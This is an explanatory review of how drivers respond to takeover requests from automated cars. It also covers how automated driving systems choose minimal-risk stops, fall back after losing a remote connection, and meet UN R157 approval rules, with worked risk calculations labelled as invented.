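A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) studied this problem on public roads in Gothenburg in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*. Thirty Volvo employees rode in a car they believed was automated, while a person in the back seat drove it with a concealed steering wheel and pedals, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Each participant received four takeover requests, each after four to six minutes of apparent automation.

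Participants looked at the road about 75% of the time when driving manually and 41% of the time under automation, when one glance away lasted about five minutes. One second after a request to take over, 8% of gazes were on the road. Many participants were looking at the instrument display, where a shrinking red bar showed how much of the six seconds they had to take over remained. Over those six seconds, they looked at the road 34% of the time, less than before the request.

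The drivers' attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal. A car travels 333 metres in that time at 80 km/h and 542 metres at 130 km/h. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), a study with the same design, found that all 30 drivers switched the automation off within 10 seconds. People were therefore driving for several seconds before their attention to the road had returned to normal.

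The warning itself probably contributed, since a countdown on the instrument panel gives drivers a reason to look down. A spoken countdown might let them keep their eyes on the road, though this experiment did not test one.

The speed and quality of a driver's response also seem to depend on different things. A simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, while how well they then drove depended more on their spare mental capacity.

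### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its baseline is a driver using automation at Level 3 or above who is doing a visual task with free hands and hears an urgent request, with no other road users to consider. The table shows the effect of changing one condition.

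| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No sound | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hands | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Urgency has the largest effect on how quickly drivers take over. Zhang and colleagues think this has more to do with motivation than ability, because drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. A short takeover time is therefore not necessarily a good sign, and the researchers advise against making it a design target.

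Handheld devices added about half a second to takeover time in the model and 1.33 seconds in the studies that made a direct comparison. Drivers can take longer to move their arms from a device to the wheel than to notice and understand the request. The researchers conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where an urgent request is possible.

Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution. Zhang and colleagues want future studies to include people over 80.

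Much less is known about sleepiness. In a handful of studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers, but many papers did not record drowsiness. More recent experiments induce drowsiness deliberately. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests reminders that combine smell and sound, first put participants through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with no other task. The experiment therefore concerns bored drivers rather than drivers absorbed in another activity.

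In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some participants were allowed to sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. To request a takeover, the car first raises the seat, then announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds and sounds a tone every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. If nobody takes over, the car stops. A Level 3 user is not allowed to sleep, so this design suits a Level 4 car.

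A sound or vibration is clearly better than a light alone, and shortened the average response time by 1.41 seconds in the few studies that compared them. Warnings that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster, though they may help them respond better. Zhang and colleagues expect preparing and training drivers to help more than inventing new signals.

### Giving the warning before the danger appears

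The best evidence that handover can work comes from a test track. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), 48 Volvo employees drove behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car three seconds away. Sixteen drivers had received a takeover request 18 seconds before the obstacle and 17 had received one 9 seconds before it, again in a Wizard of Oz car. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver.

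Gold and colleagues had issued the request just as the accident came into view. On the track, the request came at least six seconds before the lead car moved aside, so drivers had time to put down their phones and take the wheel first. All 48 steered around the balloon car, and nobody braked harshly. The early-request group steered most gently. Peak sideways acceleration was 1.4 times as high in the cruise-control group as in the early-request group, and 1.2 times as high in the late-request group as in the cruise-control group.

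An earlier study used the same scenario with a near-perfect Level 2 system and no warning, and about a third of the drivers crashed. The drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, whereas a takeover request at least makes it clear that the driver must.

No crashes among 33 drivers is encouraging, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. The early group may also have benefited from the track's layout. The balloon car was briefly visible over a crest, from about 11 to 8 seconds before the cars reached it. By then the average driver in the early group had been in control for about two seconds, whereas the late request arrived while the balloon car was visible. In thick fog, drivers would not have had this early view.

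The paper is also inconsistent about which group braked sooner. It was the early group according to the abstract, but the late group according to the results section. The speed measurements support the abstract, since only the early group slowed noticeably.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Drivers on the track took an average of 4.4 seconds to switch off the automation with the late request and 5.0 seconds with the early one. These times are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds, because the drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, whereas in most simulators a touch of the brake is enough.

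Pipkorn and colleagues plotted each driver's response separately. Thirty of the 33 had switched off the automation within about six seconds, and the other three took longer. Two of them had missed the buttons or released them too soon. The third had both feet up on the seat and was busy with a phone and a notebook, so she had to get ready before she could drive.

All three happened to be in the early group, so they had time to spare. If they had received the late request, the balloon car would have come into view before they had finished, and the automation would not have braked for it. Allowing 6 seconds, one more than the 5-second average, would have given one driver in eleven too little time.

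Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In the figures that Liang and colleagues collected, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that Pipkorn and colleagues used for their own data, about 8% of them need more than 7 seconds and about 1.2% need more than 10.

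Published average takeover times can omit the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a participant who never responds has no takeover time, and so is not included in the mean.

### Planned exits and sudden ones

Most early research studied emergencies, although many exits from an ODD are predictable. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. The engineering magazine Eureka reported, in *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, that 26 people aged 20 to 52 were observed in a simulator at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. People occupied with another task took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton criticised the habit of designing for the mean or median driver.

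Drivers may have needed less than the 25.7 seconds, since nothing hurried them. In another experiment, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. There is time for an unhurried handover before the end of a motorway, but not before an unmapped lane closure.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to the driver. The ADS would predict the takeover time from signs such as gaze and posture, then add a buffer for the driver to understand the situation and manoeuvre. In the studies they tabulated, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets allowed another 6 seconds. One experiment compared buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that at least 4 seconds were needed to keep collisions below the chosen limit.

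Suppose the ADS predicts that a driver with their feet up will need 8 seconds to take over. With a 6-second buffer, it should issue the request 14 seconds before the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. This is easy if the boundary is on the map. If the exit is sudden, the ADS cannot give that much notice, although it could drive more slowly whenever the driver looks unready.

Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when the time budget exceeds the time a driver needs, but get worse once it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who warned that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

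### Requests with no visible reason

The effect of needless takeover requests has received far less attention than reaction time. The closest recent evidence comes from *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). Eight professional driving assessors rode through real Dutch traffic jams in the back of a Wizard of Oz car, at a dummy steering wheel with a live view of the road. Experimenters triggered 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, some at random, while the assessors thought aloud.

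When the assessors could see no cause for a takeover request, they were confused and looked for one. One wondered whether they had missed something, perhaps a motorcyclist. Another guessed that traffic lights were responsible, and a third asked, "What am I doing wrong?" This search distracts drivers when they have little attention to spare. If the request included a reason, such as "tunnel ahead", the driver would know whether to look for a hazard or simply resume driving.

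A monitor with a safety margin adds to the problem, because a driver who is asked to take over while the fog is still light may conclude that the system is oversensitive.

The experiment did not measure whether needless requests made the assessors slower to respond to later ones, and sessions averaging 73 minutes would be too short to reveal much. In Zhang and colleagues' synthesis, people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over, but they had good reason to respond. To measure any slowing, an experiment would have to give drivers mostly needless requests for weeks and then time their response to a genuine one.

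Such an experiment would be realistic, since even a fairly good monitor may raise four false alarms for every real one. Apart from its effect on trust, each false alarm does some harm because it hands control from an automated system that was working within its limits to a person who, based on the Gothenburg evidence, will take about 15 seconds to start watching the road normally.

### What alert volunteers cannot show

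Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second average with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the manufacturers' figures come from test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

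Volunteers also expect to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment in Delft, each participant took over nine times, and each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. A commuter might go for weeks without an urgent request. The Gothenburg road and track experiments were more realistic, but their participants worked for a car manufacturer, had just practised the procedure, and knew a request could come at any time.

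Simulator studies seem to find that people drive worse after longer periods of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note this in *Automation Aftereffects*, and add that nobody knew how far it applied to real roads.

The most dangerous cases are too rare for any of these experiments to capture. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile (the slowest one in 100,000), for example when a driver has fallen asleep. Their synthesis covers fewer than 5,000 people, and they say it cannot be used to propose a generally safe time budget.

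Experience with commercial Level 3 systems could fill the gap, but none of the experiments above used one. Some manufacturers have recently paused theirs, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that these manufacturers cited weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow ODDs.

### Is a person a sound fallback?

Daniel Sperling, founder of the Institute of Transportation Studies at UC Davis, is sceptical of giving Level 3 cars to American drivers. "A lot can happen in 10 seconds," he told Good Morning America, referring to the time Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives drivers to respond. UN regulations use the same figure. The Gothenburg results support him, since drivers needed about 15 seconds to return to normal attention. At 130 km/h, an ADS often cannot detect a sudden obstacle 10 seconds ahead.

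Some cars give far less warning than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real vehicles requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Only a driver who was already watching the road could respond in that time.

Defenders of handover can cite the test-track finding that people with 18 seconds' warning steered more gently than those who had been steering all along. They can also cite Mercedes-Benz's statement that if a Drive Pilot user ignores increasingly urgent prompts, the car brakes to a standstill in a controlled manner with its hazard lights on. Stopping has risks of its own, but it prevents the car from continuing with nobody driving.

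The automatic stop does not help when a driver responds quickly but badly. The people who swerved onto the hard shoulder in Gold and colleagues' simulator had all taken over in time. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without first looking at the road cancels both the automation and the automatic stop. A longer countdown would not prevent this, because the driver does not have to use the extra time.

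A better rule would be for the ADS to keep driving until a camera confirms that the person has been watching the road for a few seconds, and to stop if that does not happen. The driver would still need a way to override the ADS in an emergency. The ADS has time to wait for the camera's confirmation before a planned exit from its ODD. After a sudden exit, it would have to keep driving safely outside its ODD while it waited, and a system that could do that reliably would have little need for the person as a fallback.

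## Risk analysis and simulation: choosing a minimal-risk manoeuvre

If nobody takes over, or nobody in the vehicle is able to, the ADS has to choose how and where to stop. The quickest stop is often not the safest, because a stationary vehicle in a traffic lane is a hazard. Researchers have studied this choice mainly through risk analysis and simulation, which compare manoeuvres under stated assumptions.

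### The options

ISO 23793-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2024) sorts minimal-risk manoeuvres (MRMs) into three types. In a straight stop (type 1), the vehicle brakes without following its lane. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in the lane. In a road-shoulder stop (type 3), it leaves the traffic lane before stopping. This part of the standard sets requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. Part 2, which covers the road-shoulder stop, is still a draft.

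On a bend, the difference between types 1 and 2 can be serious. A vehicle that brakes from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² needs 62 metres to stop. If the road curves with a radius of 500 metres and the vehicle goes straight, it stops 3.8 metres to one side of its proper path, more than the width of a typical lane.

ISO treats an MRM as a last resort. The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, even if that takes longer or breaks a traffic rule. The ADS may switch from one type of MRM to another during the manoeuvre, but once an MRM has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. The standard does not specify how an ADS should decide to begin an MRM, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

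An ADS also has options that the three types do not cover.

| Option | Type in ISO 23793-1 | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 1 | Brakes | Leaving the lane, or a crash from behind |
| Stop in the lane | 2 | Brakes, steering and lane detection | A crash from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | 3 | A free shoulder and a view of the lanes to cross | The lane change |
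| Drive to a safer place | No separate type | Several more minutes of driving | Time spent outside the ODD |
| Continue with restrictions | Not an MRM | A restricted domain prepared in advance | Limits that are too generous |
| Ask for remote assistance | Not an MRM | A working connection | Losing the connection |

Slowing down and continuing is acceptable only if the ODD was designed to allow it. For example, an ODD might permit 60 km/h in rain of up to 2 mm/h and 40 km/h in rain of up to 5 mm/h. A vehicle that encounters rain of 3 mm/h can then return to its ODD by slowing to 40 km/h. Without the second rule, it would still be outside its ODD at that speed. The Waterloo supervisor restricts the domain in a similar way after a fault. Brettin and colleagues report that Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower driving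 on ice.

Changing from one set of limits to another can itself be dangerous. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a vehicle following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. With invented braking figures, the safe distance at 100 km/h might grow from 30 metres to 46. A vehicle that was 35 metres behind is then 11 metres too close, and if it drops back at 2 metres per second, it needs more than five seconds to reach the new safe distance. Fraunhofer IKS proposes two thresholds for deciding whether the vehicle may continue or must begin an MRM, one for its remaining braking capacity and one for the time it needs to become safe again.

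### Adding the manoeuvre to the wait

A stop carries risk both while the vehicle is getting there and while it stands still. A simple way to compare stops is to add the two:

R = R_m + h × T

R_m is the probability of a serious crash during the manoeuvre, h is the hazard rate (the probability of a serious crash per minute of standing still), and T is the waiting time in minutes. The table applies the formula to a vehicle on a motorway in thickening fog. All the numbers are invented, and the risks are in serious crashes per million stops.

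| Stop | Manoeuvre | Standing, per minute | Total after 2 minutes | Total after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 20 | 12 | 44 | 380 |
| On the shoulder | 80 | 2 | 84 | 140 |
| At services four minutes away | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

If a remote assistant can get the vehicle moving within two minutes, stopping in the lane is safest, because changing lanes in fog is the most dangerous part of reaching the shoulder. The shoulder becomes safer than the lane when the wait exceeds six minutes, and is much safer if the vehicle has to wait half an hour for a recovery lorry. With a half-hour wait, driving on to the services is slightly safer still, even though the vehicle spends four minutes outside its ODD.

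A fault can reverse the ranking again. If the vehicle has lost the sensors that cover the lane beside it, the risk of moving to the shoulder might rise from 80 to 500. Stopping in the lane would then be safer for any wait under 48 minutes.

The ADS can seldom predict how long it will be stopped, but if the hazard rate is constant, the average wait is enough to compare the options. If nine stops in ten last two minutes and the tenth lasts an hour, the average is 7.8 minutes, and the shoulder is the better choice, with a total of 96 against 114 for the lane. Using the typical two-minute stop instead of the average would favour the lane.

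Real hazard rates vary over time. The first seconds in a lane are probably the most dangerous, before the drivers behind have noticed that the vehicle is stopping. Stopping can also cause harm without a crash. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of automated vehicles that held up traffic or emergency crews by stopping. If blocking the lane does as much harm per minute as another 10 crashes per million stops, the shoulder becomes the less harmful choice after three minutes instead of six.

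### A hierarchy of stopped states

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, proposed a hierarchy of minimal-risk conditions, so that the ADS has a suitable one for each kind of degradation. A fully working vehicle might drive to a service area. One that can no longer detect the neighbouring lane might stop in its own, and one that can no longer detect lane markings might only be able to stop in a straight line. The idea predates the paper. A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) says its author had suggested such a hierarchy years earlier to make the term "minimal-risk condition" less ambiguous.

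Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise the 2021 proposal as ordering the conditions by how restrictive they are. Whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves it. In the notation above, this can be written as

risk per hour of driving = f × (R_m + h / r)

where f is the number of such stops per hour of driving and r is the resolving rate, so that 1/r is the average wait. With a 30-minute average wait, the in-lane stop has a risk of 380 per million stops. If it happens once in 10 hours of driving, it adds 38 serious crashes per million hours, but if it happens once in 1,000 hours, it adds only 0.38. A manufacturer can therefore make a poor stopping position more acceptable by using it less often or by sending help sooner.

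Either the shoulder or the lane can be the safer place to stop, so a fixed order from best to worst would be too simple. The ADS should use the hierarchy to identify which stops it can still perform, then compare their risks over the expected wait.

### Planning the stop before the boundary

To find a safe stop, a planner typically calculates a path and speed profile to each possible stopping point. It discards any path that needs more grip or steering than the vehicle has, or that could put the vehicle in another road user's way. It then chooses the lowest-risk path left and repeats the calculation several times a second, so that a usable path is ready if something fails.

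Grip affects which stopping points a vehicle can reach. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses the example of a pedestrian crossing to show that engineers must work out the distance and speed at which a vehicle can no longer be guaranteed to meet its safety goal and can only reduce the harm. At 50 km/h, braking takes about 12 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 25 metres with 0.4. Uncertainty about the positions of other road users adds to that distance.

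Braking as hard as possible is not always safe either. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines a vehicle that is turning right across the path of an oncoming one. If it brakes too late, it stops in the other vehicle's path. At 18 km/h, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 2.5 metres to stop, so braking is safe if that path is 4 metres ahead. If the path is only 1 metre ahead, clearing the junction may be safer. The researchers set out to calculate the exact conditions under which braking is safe. A planner that stores such conditions for each manoeuvre can then choose one whose conditions hold.

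Good stopping places are often scarce where an ODD ends, for example on a motorway exit ramp. The European patent application *Precautionary Planning of Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (2023) describes a system that looks for one in advance. As the vehicle approaches a planned ODD exit, the system checks road data for emergency bays, shoulders and anything blocking them. It picks a favourable stretch and times the takeover request so that the vehicle will stop there if the driver does not respond.

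Suppose the ODD ends in 2,000 metres and there is an emergency bay at 1,450. At 130 km/h, a 10-second handover followed by braking at 4 m/s² takes 524 metres. If the vehicle issues the request as late as possible, 1,476 metres from now, it has already passed the bay and will stop in the road at the boundary. To stop at the bay, it must issue the request after 926 metres. The driver then takes over about 15 seconds earlier than necessary, but this is a small drawback compared with the benefit of a much better place to stop. Tandon and colleagues report that in Austin in 2024, several automated vehicles partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, when they pulled over because of severe weather.

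This kind of planning works for ODD exits that the ADS can foresee. For sudden exits, the planner can only continuously track the nearest good stopping place, which on some roads is kilometres away.

### Braking when the connection fails

Remote assistance for an ADS and remote driving both depend on a radio connection. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the vehicle directly, often without an ADS on board. A common fallback for remotely driven vehicles is to brake to a standstill as soon as the connection fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Braunschweig, simulated how this braking would affect the car behind.

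The researchers took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit. Each scene was a single video frame in which one vehicle was following another. In the simulation, the vehicle in front lost its connection and braked at 3.41 m/s², which is firm but well below a car's maximum. The driver behind responded after a fixed reaction time, braking at a constant 3.41 m/s² in one model and more gradually in the other. They then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

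| Reaction time | Firm stop, constant braking behind | Firm stop, gradual braking behind | Gentle stop, constant braking behind | Gentle stop, gradual braking behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 47% | 6% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 73% | 19% | 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 86% | 37% | 83% |

The rates are high because people follow each other closely. If two vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second avoids a crash only if its time gap is at least equal to its driver's reaction time. With a gap of 1.5 seconds and a reaction time of 2 seconds, they collide at about 25 km/h. This also explains why harder braking by both vehicles made little difference. At 6.5 m/s² and a 1-second reaction time, the rate with the gradual model was 10%, compared with 9% before.

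Gentle braking prevents many crashes from behind, but a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h then needs 57 metres to stop instead of 28, with nobody steering. The simulation could not measure the danger of this unsteered travel because it modelled only the two vehicles' motion along the road. It also left out automatic emergency braking in the car behind, which would prevent some of the collisions. The longest reaction times are cautious values that engineers use to cover nearly all drivers. Many alert drivers would therefore do better than the bottom rows indicate.

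Brettin and colleagues stress that the percentages are shares of scenes, not crash frequencies. They did not model how often connections fail or how often another vehicle is close behind. If the connection failed once in 1,000 hours, another vehicle were close behind 30% of the time, and 8% of those cases ended in a collision, there would be one crash in about 42,000 hours. With one failure in 100,000 hours, there would be one crash in about 4 million hours. The simulation is good evidence that braking in a straight line can be unsafe, but it cannot show how large the danger is in practice.

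Researchers in Munich have proposed a partial solution called the free corridor. The remote operator sees the path the vehicle would follow if the connection failed, and must drive so that this path stays clear. For a stop from 50 km/h, the corridor must be 57 metres long with gentle braking, which forces the operator to drive slowly in busy streets. Firm braking shortens it to 28 metres but brings back the risk of a rear-end crash. A pedestrian can also step into the corridor after the connection has failed.

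### When the manoeuvre itself is outside the ODD

Even a vehicle with a complete ADS has a similar problem if it begins to stop only after leaving its ODD, because the ADS then has to perform the manoeuvre in conditions its designers excluded. For example, they may have excluded thick fog because the cameras cannot detect lane markings in it, but an in-lane stop depends on those cameras. Starting the manoeuvre early solves this for planned exits, and leaving a margin before the ODD limit helps with gradual ones. After a sudden exit, the vehicle needs a manoeuvre that still works outside the ODD.

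A simple stopping manoeuvre that needs few sensors is suitable in only a few places. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examines a slow, unmanned vehicle for motorway hard shoulders, which does not sense its surroundings in its "safe halt" mode. If the vehicle fails to stop in this mode, it could drift into the right-hand lane or hit a car that has stopped ahead. According to the analysis, people on foot could easily step aside because the vehicle moves so slowly, but people sitting in the stopped car would have little chance to react. If the vehicle were travelling at motorway speed, people on foot would also have little chance to get out of the way.

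Companies often present remote help as a way to extend an ODD, but if the connection is then lost, the vehicle may have no system that can stop it safely. The 2026 paper by Brettin and colleagues addresses this problem.

Their solution is to give remote operation its own ODD. Remote operators may drive or assist the vehicle only where it could still complete an adequate MRM without them. A dedicated on-board system, which may be separate from the ADS, performs this manoeuvre. The limit of remote operation then depends on what the vehicle can do alone, so engineers no longer have to prove that a mobile network will never fail. The British guide BSI Flex 1886 also calls for enough self-driving ability on board to perform an MRM when the connection fails, and states that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

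The proposal conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which defines an MRM as a function of the ADS and rules out a dedicated system. The conflict is partly a matter of definition, but there is a practical reason to separate the MRM from the ADS. If the ADS can't handle a condition, a second system that shares its sensors and software probably can't either.

### The construction-site test

Brettin and colleagues' main example is a vehicle that needs remote help to get through roadworks. Under their rule, the operator may help only if the dedicated system could perform an MRM at any point along the way.

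How demanding that is depends on the site. In a hypothetical example, a single lane runs between cones for 300 metres, without a shoulder. The vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h when the connection fails halfway through. The dedicated system could stop in the lane, which takes 17 metres at a gentle 2 m/s², but it would have to recognise the cones and any workers, and the vehicle would then block the only lane until help arrived. It could instead drive the remaining 150 metres in 18 seconds, but it would then be driving through roadworks by itself, which the ADS could not do.

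If the dedicated system can do neither, the vehicle has to stop before the site or take another route, and remote help is no use there. The rule is clear, but the result is often disappointing. The researchers acknowledge that their approach limits how far remote help can extend an ODD, and that a vehicle with such a system is a Level 4 vehicle, because no driver is available as a fallback.

The proposal should work best where the ADS can perceive the road but cannot decide what to do, such as whether it may cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry. The operator makes the decision, and the vehicle can still stop by itself. The proposal will help least where the ADS cannot perceive the road at all, since a dedicated system would need better perception than the ADS.

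The paper's detailed example uses weather instead of roadworks. The ADS can drive on a dry motorway at up to 80 km/h, remote operation with the dedicated system also covers rain, and neither covers snow. An authority might then permit the vehicle in summer but not in winter. If it snows in summer, the researchers expect the ADS to perform an MRM as the snow begins, which assumes that the monitor detects it promptly. They have not built or simulated the dedicated system, so it remains unknown whether such a system can be much simpler than an ADS.

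### Leaving the stopped state

Most studies of MRMs end when the vehicle stops, but Kröger and Brettin study what happens after a privately owned vehicle has reached a minimal-risk condition. A remote operator must then decide whether to leave it there, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place.

The right choice depends partly on why the vehicle stopped. Their list of nearly 30 causes has three groups. The largest, with 17, covers problems that arise inside the ODD, such as a software error, an interrupted radio connection or a local fog bank. Four causes involve reaching or exceeding the ODD's limits. The other six are events the designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaviour by passengers. The groups overlap, since a fog bank is also an ODD exit if the ODD excludes fog. For the operator, it matters more whether the problem will clear up without repair, as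 fog does but a broken sensor does not.

Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for moving a vehicle that has stopped in a motorway lane, though moving it can make things worse. The connection may fail halfway, a faulty vehicle may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary vehicle may not expect it to move.

A vehicle on the hard shoulder is usually safer, so the operator may leave it there even after the fog has lifted and the ADS is working normally. A vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² to rejoin the traffic takes 11 seconds to reach 80 km/h, during which a lorry already travelling at that speed gains 123 metres on it. The comparison between stopping places should therefore include the risk of setting off again, which the formula above omits.

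Rules differ on who may authorise the vehicle to resume, as Kröger and Brettin describe them.

| Rule | What must happen before the vehicle resumes |
|---|---|
| EU regulation | Self-checks by the ADS, an on-board or remote operator, or both confirm that the cause is gone |
| German rules | The operator approves a manoeuvre proposed by the ADS or chooses among several, and suggests another if the vehicle asks for one |
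| Swiss rules | The operator approves or chooses as in Germany, but if the ADS cannot move the vehicle, only a driver on the spot may do so |
| ISO 23793-1 | A human always interacts with the system |

The EU wording, "and/or", appears to let a vehicle clear itself to continue, whereas ISO always requires a person to clear it. Requiring a person guards against an ADS that wrongly registers its fault as resolved, but it also lengthens the wait, which is dangerous in a traffic lane. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a vehicle whose fault persists, or for one that could continue with reduced performance.

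They also drew up "scenario trees" for five of the causes. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and leads through yes-or-no questions to the possible outcomes. In most cases the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, and the branches have no probabilities. The trees are a good way to find situations that a safety plan has overlooked, but they can't show which of those situations are common.

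In some trees, staying and moving both end up unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive where its MRM could end that way, even if the ADS can handle the driving. This would extend the rule for remote operation to the ADS. It would also exclude many ordinary roads, such as long tunnels and bridges without a shoulder, unless help could arrive very quickly.

### Rates that have to come from the road

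A manufacturer needs measured rates to use any of these comparisons for a real decision, and measuring them takes a lot of driving. In the invented motorway example, the hazard rate for a vehicle stopped in a lane was 12 serious crashes per million minutes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a manufacturer would need about 250,000 minutes stopped in lanes without a serious crash, or more than 8,000 half-hour stops. If each vehicle made one such stop every 1,000 hours of driving, the fleet would have to drive for over 8 million hours.

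Records of ordinary breakdowns could supply part of this sooner, because a stationary car on a hard shoulder is in much the same danger whether a person or an ADS was driving it. They would be less useful for estimating the risk of the manoeuvre itself, such as how often an ADS with a failed sensor crashes while changing lanes in fog. Showing that this risk is below the 80 per million in the example would take about 37,500 such manoeuvres without a serious crash, and nobody would want to perform them on public roads.

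## Regulations and approval tests: what a vehicle must do at the boundary

The most detailed rules on leaving an ODD apply to Level 3 cars on motorways. They are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, which national authorities use to decide whether to approve a model. It covers roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first edition limited the system to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

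The text is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement for a vote in March 2027. The supplement mainly concerns how national authorities consult one another and would not change what the car does at its boundary.

### Recognising the boundary

Under R157, the conditions for switching the system on also determine the boundary. The car must be on the right kind of road, the weather and the road must allow automated driving, the driver must be available and wearing a seat belt, and there must be no relevant failures. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally issue a takeover request at once.

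Under R157, the manufacturer declares which kinds of situation will trigger a request, and the system must recognise "all situations" that need one. Read literally, this allows no missed exits, and no real monitor can meet that standard. R157 sets no limit on false alarms, so a manufacturer that tried to comply with the literal wording would set its alarm threshold very low and interrupt drivers constantly.

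R157 treats planned events, such as the end of the motorway, differently from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request "upon detection". The timing is therefore measured from when the monitor detects the event, even if conditions changed much earlier.

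### A tunnel at 60 km/h

German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under R157 in 2021, when the system did not work in tunnels. A tunnel on the map is a planned event. If the car approaches one at 60 km/h while the driver is watching a film on its screen, it must be at least 201 metres from the entrance when it asks the driver to take over. That distance allows 167 metres for a ten-second wait and 35 for braking.

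Any film the driver is watching stops as soon as the takeover request begins. The driver sees a warning and also hears or feels one. Within four seconds, or 67 metres, the warning must intensify and include a vibration or a tug. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless something is in the way.

If the driver still hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may start its minimal-risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes at up to 4 m/s², coming to rest about four seconds later. Mercedes-Benz describes the same sequence. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver must restart the car to use it again.

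R157 sets a minimum wait of ten seconds but no maximum, although for a planned event a longer wait means an earlier request. After an unplanned exit, a car that waited twenty seconds would still comply with the timing rule.

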